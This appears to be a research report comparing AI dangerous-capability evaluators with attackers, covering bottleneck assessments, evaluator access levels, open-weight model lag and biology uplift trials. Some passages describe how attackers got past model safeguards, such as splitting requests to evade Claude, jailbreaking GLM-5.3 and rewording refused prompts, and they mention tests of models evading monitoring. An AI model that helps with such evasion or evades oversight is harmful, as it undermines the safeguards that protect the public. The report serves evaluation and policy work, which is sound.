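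The 12% figure assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With two tries, the chance of completing a step rises to 91%, and the chance of completing all six rises to 57%. With three tries, the chance of completing all six is 85%. Extra months could therefore help an attacker a great deal by allowing retries, but this depends on how much time and material each failure wastes. A criminal can send another deceptive email in a minute, but a failed laboratory procedure may waste weeks of work and scarce materials, and the attacker may not realise that it failed. Success at different steps may also be correlated, since a team that is good at one is probably good at others, which would raise the chance of completing all six above 12% even without retries.

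A long chain of steps doesn't cancel out the effect of many attackers, either. The 2% chance in the earlier example could come from six steps, each with about a 52% chance of success.

What helps evaluators most is a step that stays hard however often someone tries it. If $p_i$ is the chance that the attacker ever completes step $i$, then

$$P(\text{all steps}) \le \min_i p_i.$$

If one required step of an attack has only a 1% chance of succeeding, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, even if the model makes every other step trivial. Evaluators can therefore make an inability argument by showing that there is one reliable bottleneck, without showing that the model is bad at everything.

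This lets evaluators concentrate their effort too. In the illustration, they could spend all 10 of a pathway's person-days on its hardest step. If the attackers divided their 390 person-days equally among six steps, they would spend 65 on that step, and their advantage would be 6.5 times instead of 39. But they would probably spend more than a sixth of their time on the step that was stopping them, so their advantage would be somewhere between those two figures.

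### Bottleneck assessments

AI companies already make this kind of argument. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls it a bottleneck assessment. Experts study past cases to find the bottlenecks. Evaluators then build tests that approximate those bottlenecks and compare the model's results with a baseline, often human expert performance. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert on a key task, evaluators can treat this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This inference assumes that the danger begins only when novices get close to expert level.

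If a model gets past every bottleneck the experts can identify, the company can add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation, such as an uplift study that covers a large part of a realistic attack.

OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for novices trying to make a known biological threat. Astra passed the company's threshold on three of four tests of this skill, once OpenAI had counted refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model. On the fourth, which involves finding errors in published procedures, it scored 45%, below the 54% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. Despite this result, OpenAI decided to treat the model as able to help novices. That seems right, because the four tests measure much the same skill and a low score on one of them doesn't mean that an attacker would be stuck.

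OpenAI does rely on a bottleneck for its higher threshold, which concerns helping experts develop a new threat. Astra fell short on all four current design tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was below the threshold. These results are reasonable evidence about the model's skill at design. But OpenAI says it was hard to decide what score should count as dangerous on three of the tests, and for those it drew partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

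The company also lists other bottlenecks for such attackers, including generating ideas, practical laboratory help and automating the laboratory. It doesn't have to show that Astra fails at all of these, but if it relies on Astra failing at design, it must assume that every attacker needs the model for design. An attacker who could get a design from a colleague or from specialised software wouldn't be stopped by that failure, and might still benefit from Astra's help with the laboratory work.

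### How a bottleneck claim fails

The most common danger is probably that an attacker will use a route evaluators didn't test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at inventing new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody evaluated. It also notes that evaluators need different tests for whether a model can help someone build a weapon and whether it can help someone steal one.

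In the hospital case, a bottleneck on exploiting the software flaw doesn't stop a deceptive email or a stolen password. Evaluators need a bottleneck on every route, so they still face much of the breadth problem that bottlenecks seemed to solve.

The best solution is for evaluators to test a step that all three routes share, so that one test covers them all. However the criminal gets in, they still have to reach the important files without the hospital's staff noticing in time to stop them. But that step may no longer be hard enough to stop most attempts. On a set of shorter challenges from Irregular, Astra's average success rate was 100% at simulated network attacks and 52% at evading detection.

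Bottlenecks can also disappear after the evaluation. A model may fail with the tools available on release day and pass with better ones a few months later, so the Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or treating results as valid for a limited time. Evaluators also usually test one model at a time, whereas an attacker can combine two. If one model produces good ideas but can't carry them out, and another can carry out ideas but not produce good ones, each may fail its bottleneck assessment while the pair would pass. Some real attackers already use several models.

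An attacker's staff can also make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not reach its higher biological threshold because the model had weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and misplaced confidence, and often made errors that only experts would catch. But that threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire experts to catch the errors. The weak original ideas are a stronger reason, because the team would need one of a few world-leading specialists to supply better ones.

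These assessments can also overstate the risk, because they usually leave out barriers unrelated to AI, such as the difficulty of obtaining dangerous materials.

### Can evaluators concentrate as attackers do?

Much of the work of elicitation isn't specific to one risk. A good scaffold, a reliable way to run many attempts and a model that doesn't refuse can help with every pathway. Suppose the twenty testers spend half of their 400 person-days on general work of this kind and divide the rest equally. If the general work is fully useful everywhere, each pathway benefits from

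$$200 + \frac{200}{40} = 205$$

person-days, and the attackers' advantage falls from 39 times to about 1.9. If a day of general work is worth only a fifth of a day of specific work, each pathway gets the equivalent of 45 days and the advantage is about 8.7 times.

The more optimistic figure is plausible for hacking. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, which used its standard Codex scaffold, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. General work helps less with biology, where evaluators need unpublished laboratory data and specialists who can tell a workable plan from one that is convincing but wrong.

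Evaluators can also save their effort for the models and risks that need it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a low-effort first check that compares a new model with one the company has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, more demanding tests may be unnecessary. Anthropic similarly skips work such as uplift trials for some models that don't advance the frontier. This doesn't help much with a company's strongest model, which attackers are most likely to want.

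Specialist testers come closest to matching an attacker's focus. SecureBio works on biological risks and Irregular on hacking, so neither has to cover the whole list. A three-person specialist team with 130 working days would exactly match the attackers in the illustration. But covering all 40 pathways this way would take 120 people, so companies could afford it for only a few. Specialists can also run short of time. The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts on its own.

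Even focused exercises are small. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave experts 16 hours each to work on one of two scientific problems with the model's help. Sixteen people worked on each problem, or about 32 eight-hour person-days per problem. The attackers in the illustration would spend about twelve times as much time. No plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though it's hard to know how much of that is due to the model and how much to the deadline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the higher biological threshold. But he expects someone will eventually find a way around such models' weaknesses, and he isn't convinced this method of testing would reveal it in advance.

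That worry applies to specialists in general. They can go as deep as an attacker only on pathways that someone has already thought of.

### The historical ciphers

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, as AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

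This is a harmless example of what happens when many people each bring their own goal to a powerful model. None of the 21 evaluations that OpenAI named for Astra's severe risks involves old ciphers, and none needed to. Enthusiasts tried the ciphers anyway and quickly found out what the models could do. People with harmful goals could find out in the same way what a model can do along a harmful pathway that evaluators left out.

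The ciphers are weaker evidence that long, concentrated effort beats evaluators. Church needed six hours, which would fit into even a short evaluation. Nobody had tried and failed to elicit this ability before the release, so the enthusiasts didn't outdo any evaluation. People who spent weeks on a cipher and made no progress are also less likely to have made the news.

Deciphering a letter is also much easier to attempt than most serious attacks. A wrong guess has almost no consequences, the solver can usually recognize a right answer because the text makes sense, and nobody is trying to stop them. It also requires nothing like the laboratory work that follows a biological design. If an evaluator had thought of giving Astra the 1809 letter before its release, the test might have taken one working day.

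## What do evaluators have that attackers lack?

Evaluators can use versions of a model that attackers can't get, and they don't have to hide what they are doing. These advantages could make up for a short evaluation window. But to match one attacker with six months, one evaluator with METR's ten business days would have to get as much done in a day as the attacker does in thirteen business days. This is difficult but possible if the attacker would spend most of the six months trying to get the model to comply.

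### What special access saves

Evaluators' most valuable access is probably to the helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. An attacker who gets a poor answer from the public version can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability or was trained not to help, and may spend days rewording a request that the model can't answer.

The researchers behind *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, had to work without helpful-only models, as attackers do. They asked several models chemistry questions that were too innocent to trigger refusals, then rewrote them as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, both from 2024, got 70 to 75% of the innocent questions right. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, but o1 complied with fewer than 15%. If o1's willingness to answer had nothing to do with whether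 it knew the answer, a dangerous request would have got a correct answer at most

$$0.15 \times 0.75 \approx 11\%$$

of the time. A helpful-only version could have shown the evaluators nearly everything the model knew on the first try. Attackers can keep rewording their requests, so refusals may cost them time without stopping them.

Raw reasoning text helps evaluators find out why a model failed. If the model gives up on the practice hospital network, its reasoning might show that it found the software flaw but misread a tool's error message, a problem the evaluators could fix in an hour. Users of the public version often see only a summary of the reasoning, so the criminal might learn only that the model gave up. Raw reasoning can also help evaluators tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability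 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Some evaluators can also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Without them, evaluators have to run a test many times to find a rare success. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts they need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

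That is about 300 attempts if $p$ is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. When the task has one short correct answer, evaluators can calculate $p$ from the log-probabilities after a single run. This doesn't work for breaking into a network, which a model can do in too many ways to list.

Evaluators who can fine-tune a model don't have to search for the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues think this gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. Some companies also let ordinary customers fine-tune their models, but evaluators may be able to use harmful training data that the company would reject from a customer. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can train a model on examples they don't have. Fine-tuning should therefore help more with familiar kinds of software flaw than with new ones.

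The developer's staff also know what went into the training data, which scaffolds work best and where earlier versions failed. An attacker would have to rediscover much of this by trial and error. Outside evaluators usually get only some of this information. In a 2025 evaluation, for example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results.

Companies can also hire specialists openly. They can advertise for a virologist, check applicants' backgrounds and tell the person they hire exactly what the test is about. The specialist can then describe the task to the model just as plainly and run hundreds of attempts without worrying that someone will close the account.

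These advantages matter most when safeguards would otherwise block the work, and much less when a request looks innocent. A helpful-only version would probably have saved the bird flu researcher very little time, since the help was mostly clerical.

### Three levels of access for outsiders

Outside evaluators get these advantages only if the developer agrees. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3):

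| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and outputs, including from checkpoints and helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters that evaluators can switch off | Basic facts about training data, tools and safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed evaluation methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
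| AL3, "white-box" | Also full access to the model's internal workings and its filters | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and the third when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

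As of January 2026, outside tests were mostly black-box. AI companies had provided parts of AL2 at various times, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and had shown the American and British testing institutes how some of their safeguards worked. But no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model, and none appeared to have had more than 20 business days. Some tests did not even meet AL1. For example, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

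METR's later test of GPT-5.6 Sol used a "railfree" version and raw reasoning, which gave it much of the model access in AL1. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks are long enough for AL3, but Apollo's complaint about narrowed access shows that a long visit doesn't guarantee the rest of the access in that level. The strongest case that evaluators have advantages over attackers therefore applies to developers' own staff, and outsiders can rarely check how well those staff used their advantages.

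### Why companies limit access

Companies have security reasons for keeping outsiders at a distance. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied these reasons with funding from Google. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and identified seven risks:

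- Someone steals the model, either by copying its weights or by training another model on its outputs.
- Someone learns enough about how the company made the model to build a similar one.
- Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor.
- Someone finds a way past its safeguards.
- Sensitive information gets out by accident.
- An attacker steals an evaluator's login details.
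- An evaluator's access stays open after the test ends, and an attacker uses it.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. After that, anyone could have the access that Meta had meant for a small group.

Hurel and colleagues draw most of their other examples from outside evaluations, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. But attackers do target testing systems. For example, the Russian-speaking group went looking for an unreleased Claude model.

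These risks are a better reason to grant access carefully than to limit it. Hurel and colleagues reject blanket restrictions. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the weights on the developer's servers while evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface or on site, using accounts that expire. They think companies could already provide AL2 safely.

Hurel and colleagues use the same three access levels as Charnock and colleagues, but they put raw reasoning in AL2 rather than AL1. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore partly reach AL2 under Hurel and colleagues' definition but not under Charnock and colleagues'. A company that claims to provide "AL2 access" should also list what the evaluators got.

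Giving more outsiders access to a helpful-only model can improve the evaluation, but each one is another person attackers could rob or bribe. If a company argues that its evaluators outperform attackers because of their special access, it also has to show that attackers won't gain the same access.

### What slows attackers down

Attackers have to spend part of their time and money on problems that evaluators don't have. The most obvious is secrecy. Bringing in another person adds skill and labour, but that person might talk. Suppose each member of a group has a 3% chance of exposing the plot. If these chances are independent, a group of 12 stays secret with probability

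$$0.97^{12} \approx 0.69,$$

and a group of 30 with probability 0.40. An attacker who can afford thirty people may therefore be better off with twelve.

Members of a criminal group also have reasons to distrust each other. They may keep contacts or stolen passwords to themselves, and a leader who fears informers will tell each of them as little as possible. Two members can then waste weeks on the same mistake because neither knows what the other has tried.

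Attackers also find it harder to buy what they need. A company can order laboratory equipment and ask the supplier for help when it doesn't work. An attacker may need a front business or a middleman, and can't easily explain to the supplier what the equipment is for. Hackers have much less trouble with this because they can rent servers and download most of their tools.

Evaluators can also give the model the whole problem, while attackers who hide a project's purpose may get less useful help. The weapons cell in Yemen split up its requests to get past Claude's safeguards. A model that sees only one harmless-looking piece of a guidance system can't point out that the piece won't work with the others.

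Bans disrupt attackers less than one might expect. The operator of the unauthorised service for scientists was back within days. Attackers whose agents keep written records, as the Changsha group's did, can probably continue their work from a new account.

Perhaps the greatest burden on attackers is that they can't openly consult experts, while evaluators can hire them. Extra months help attackers only if they can find out what went wrong and try something better. This is hardest in biology, where a failure can go unnoticed and asking a virologist about it could lead to arrest.

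Money doesn't remove all of these problems. Attackers can buy computing and equipment, but no customer can buy the helpful-only version of a closed model, and an outsider who has a large budget and asks strange questions attracts attention. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant didn't work properly despite the group's $30 million.

Still, lost time alone doesn't erase the attacker's time advantage. If an attacker loses 30% of the 130 working days to secrecy, procurement and new accounts, and safeguards waste half of what remains, about 45 useful days are left, more than four times METR's ten. To have an overall advantage, evaluators need something that more time wouldn't give the attacker, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse or an expert who can spot a fatal error.

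### When the advantage runs out

An attacker who has the model's weights, whether stolen or published, can remove the refusal training, read the raw reasoning and fine-tune the model, and the company can't ban them.

An attacker can also wait for someone else to publish an open-weight model that is equally good. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI estimated how long this takes for hacking. They compared models on an index that combines several hacking tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

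| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (best open-weight model) | August to September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | September 2026 | 171 |

The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about six to seven months behind the best closed models. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

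How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, better than two leading American models that were only about two months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

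The lag grows until the next open model arrives, so today's figure can also be longer than the time an attacker had to wait. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how much a closed model's safeguards slow the attacker down. Suppose a project would take $D$ months with an unrestricted model and $s$ times as long with the closed one. If an equally good open model will arrive in $L$ months, waiting is faster when

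$$L + D < sD, \quad \text{or} \quad D > \frac{L}{s-1}.$$

With a lag of 6.5 months, if the safeguards double the time an attacker's project takes ($s = 2$), waiting is better only if the project would take more than 6.5 months without them. If the safeguards make it take five times as long, that threshold falls to about seven weeks. If they block the work completely, the attacker loses nothing by waiting and can use the time to collect materials or build a scaffold.

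A newly released open model may have hardly any working safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have found similarly weak safeguards in the previous model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

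The attacker doesn't need much money either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for two Claude models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that another Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to run everything at home may have to wait longer for an equally capable model. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by up to a year.

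Waiting also gives defenders time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similarly capable models were widely available. An attacker who waits may therefore get a better tool but find fewer targets it works on. A hospital that is slow to install updates would benefit less from this head start.

The reason evaluators cleared the closed model matters to the inability argument. If they cleared it because its safeguards held, that protection may be irrelevant in half a year. If they used a helpful-only version and it still couldn't do the job, an equally good open model probably can't either, though attackers will have longer to try. But open models keep improving. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, one as good at hacking as Astra would arrive in March or April 2027, and a better one later. AISI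 cautions that open models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Its results and Epoch AI's estimate cover only hacking, so they don't show how long someone planning a biological attack would have to wait.

### Which attackers can evaluators outperform?

Evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can. Even with six months to work, an amateur has no helpful-only version of the model (one not trained to refuse harmful requests) and may not recognise the model's mistakes. The main danger comes later, when someone publishes an open model and a scaffold that automates most of the work, because an amateur may then need very little skill.

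Professional criminals are harder to compare with evaluators. Hackers get quick feedback, and some steal computing power, so several of the burdens above hardly affect them. But many of them don't try to get the most out of a model. Sanabria (2026) observes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want easy money, avoid extra work, and still earn enough by exploiting flaws that are several years old. Evaluators who work hard on elicitation may therefore be well ahead of the typical criminal, although Sanabria expects criminals to switch to AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

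Trained specialists who work alone could do better than evaluators within their own narrow field, because they can recognise a wrong answer without asking anyone. Evaluators still have the advantage while the best models are closed and their safeguards hold. For specialists who can wait for an open model, the main disadvantage is the delay.

The claim that evaluators have resources attackers lack is much weaker for well-funded states, as Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024. A state can employ its own virologists and hackers, buy equipment through legitimate institutions and run open models on its own computers. If it has an AI industry, it may be able to get a helpful-only model from a domestic company. Barnett and Thiergart also cite experts who believed that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, which would give them the same access as evaluators. A company that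 wants to rule out misuse by such a state can't assume that its own evaluators tried harder, so it needs evidence that the model would add little to what the state can already do.

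## What have uplift studies found, and how long did they run?

Uplift studies usually give each participant between a few hours and two working days, while an amateur may spend months finding out what a model can do. The main exception is a laboratory trial that gave each participant 156 hours over eight weeks, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. That is about 20 eight-hour days, almost exactly the EU's example of a testing period. An attacker who works full time for six months has more than 1,000 hours.

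In these studies, models clearly helped people answer biology questions and sometimes helped them write better plans. It is much less clear that they helped beginners finish laboratory work.

"Uplift" also means different things in different studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a technical term because the term doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity estimated or whether the effect was good or bad.

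### Planning exercises

The best-known early trials date from 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, either with the internet alone or with a language model as well. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance 64% of the time. RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, so its result is weak evidence about today's models. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, also in 2024. It found at most mild uplift, which wasn't significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

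Developers have since run many small trials. In Anthropic's early trials, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and a control group had only basic internet resources. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one unusually good participant could have shifted the average a lot.

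To test Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The grading scheme included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any one would ruin the procedure. Twelve people with a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten people with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

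An older Anthropic trial provides very weak evidence that calendar time may matter as well as working hours. People using Claude Opus 4.5 also had 16 hours, but spread over four days, and they averaged 5.6 critical failures. They did better than the people who had the newer Opus 4.6 and three days, perhaps because they had an extra night to think. However, each group had ten people, and Anthropic says only that the different conditions may explain some of the differences.

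In June, Anthropic studied how much time a model saves. It paired six biologists with people skilled at using models and gave each pair 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against a crop disease. Three of the pairs included a plant disease specialist, but two of the three pairs without one did better than all of them. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If 16 hours counts as two working days, the pairs worked 20 to 48 times faster with the model. Nobody did the task without it, so these figures are based on the graders' guesses. If they are even roughly right, a two-day trial can cover planning that would once have taken an attacker months. Laboratory work is harder to speed up because a model can't make cells grow faster.

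Amazon ran the largest trial. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked there, had 527 people write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most had taken a relevant university-level course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. Some used a search engine and others used an unreleased Amazon model. The first session lasted six hours. One group worked without the model on the first day, then returned for four more hours to improve their plans with it.

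The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the threshold.

Nobody revised a plan without the model on the second day, which is a serious flaw for judging the effect of time. A plan might have improved only because its writer had four more hours, or a night to think about it. Extra time alone couldn't have produced a finding of material uplift, because that finding also required the model to improve new plans. But the separate figures for revised plans may partly reflect the effect of extra time.

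To allow for its short sessions, Amazon told the expert graders not to penalise brief notes if the writer could probably have filled in the details, since a real attacker might have weeks or months. A missing crucial step still lowered the score. The instruction makes up for the limited time to write, but not for the limited time to discover a mistake.

The most recent trial, from November, is also one of the shortest. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave 20 people five hours to plan a dangerous virology procedure, ten using its Beam model and ten using another model, Kimi K3. The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users averaged 6.6. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, so the other two Kimi users must have scored 66 points between them.

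Reflection's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift seems much too strong. Ten people used each model, but no group worked without one, so the trial couldn't measure uplift. The median score of zero isn't very reassuring either, because an evaluator should worry most about the few people who do well. If 2 people in 10 score above zero, the true share of novices who would do so could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%.

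### The Active Site trial

The eight-week laboratory trial is much better evidence about what beginners can do. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

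Each participant worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for making a virus from scratch. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions. They chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model.

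Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio below 1 means that the group with models did worse, but this ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, the group with models would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

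Active Site notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

The trial also had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90% power, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling the odds from a completion rate of 6.6% gives a rate of about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect even if models had nearly doubled the number of people who finished.

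More people completed the individual tasks, which makes those results less noisy:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, with a p-value of 0.025. However, models might have influenced who kept attending, so this comparison is no longer purely random.

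Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which combines starting assumptions with the data to estimate how probable each possible effect is. The analysis allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. They put the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result, although other versions of it gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

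The group with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step, except the final step of assembling DNA. For each task, they estimated the probability that models helped people reach a later step, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%. This progress matters because an attacker who is nearly done in week eight might finish by week twelve, even though an unfinished virus is useless to them.

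### What did forecasters expect?

The results surprised most of the people who tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

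Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their estimates. A small revision seems right because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The forecasters also expected slow progress. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures may well be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations.

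### Biology on a computer

Another study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much more uplift. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve on a computer. One cohort had ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other had 47 people who had studied science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with models or without.

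The time limit ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. Across all the problems, models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.

On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Safeguards didn't seem to be much of an obstacle, as about 90% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble with them.

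The exception was the longest task, on which people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants without models didn't have to find it.

### Can both results be right?

The two February studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. The main studies also differ in who took part and how long they had:

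| Study | Participants | Time each | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 156 hours over eight weeks | Mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Mostly mid-2025 models, safeguards on | Problems on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% |
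| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 trained biologists | 16 hours over three days | Helpful-only Mythos Preview; Opus 4.6 | Written protocol | Mythos beat internet only; no complete protocols |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 12 people in pairs | 16 hours | Mythos 5 | Defence against a crop disease | Most non-specialist pairs beat the specialists; no control group |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited training | 6 hours, or 10 for one group | Amazon model before added safeguards | Written attack plans | Material uplift for one of four weapon types |
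| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people | 5 hours | Beam or Kimi K3 | Written plan | 17 people scored zero; no control group |

Both groups of researchers used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain the difference between the February results.

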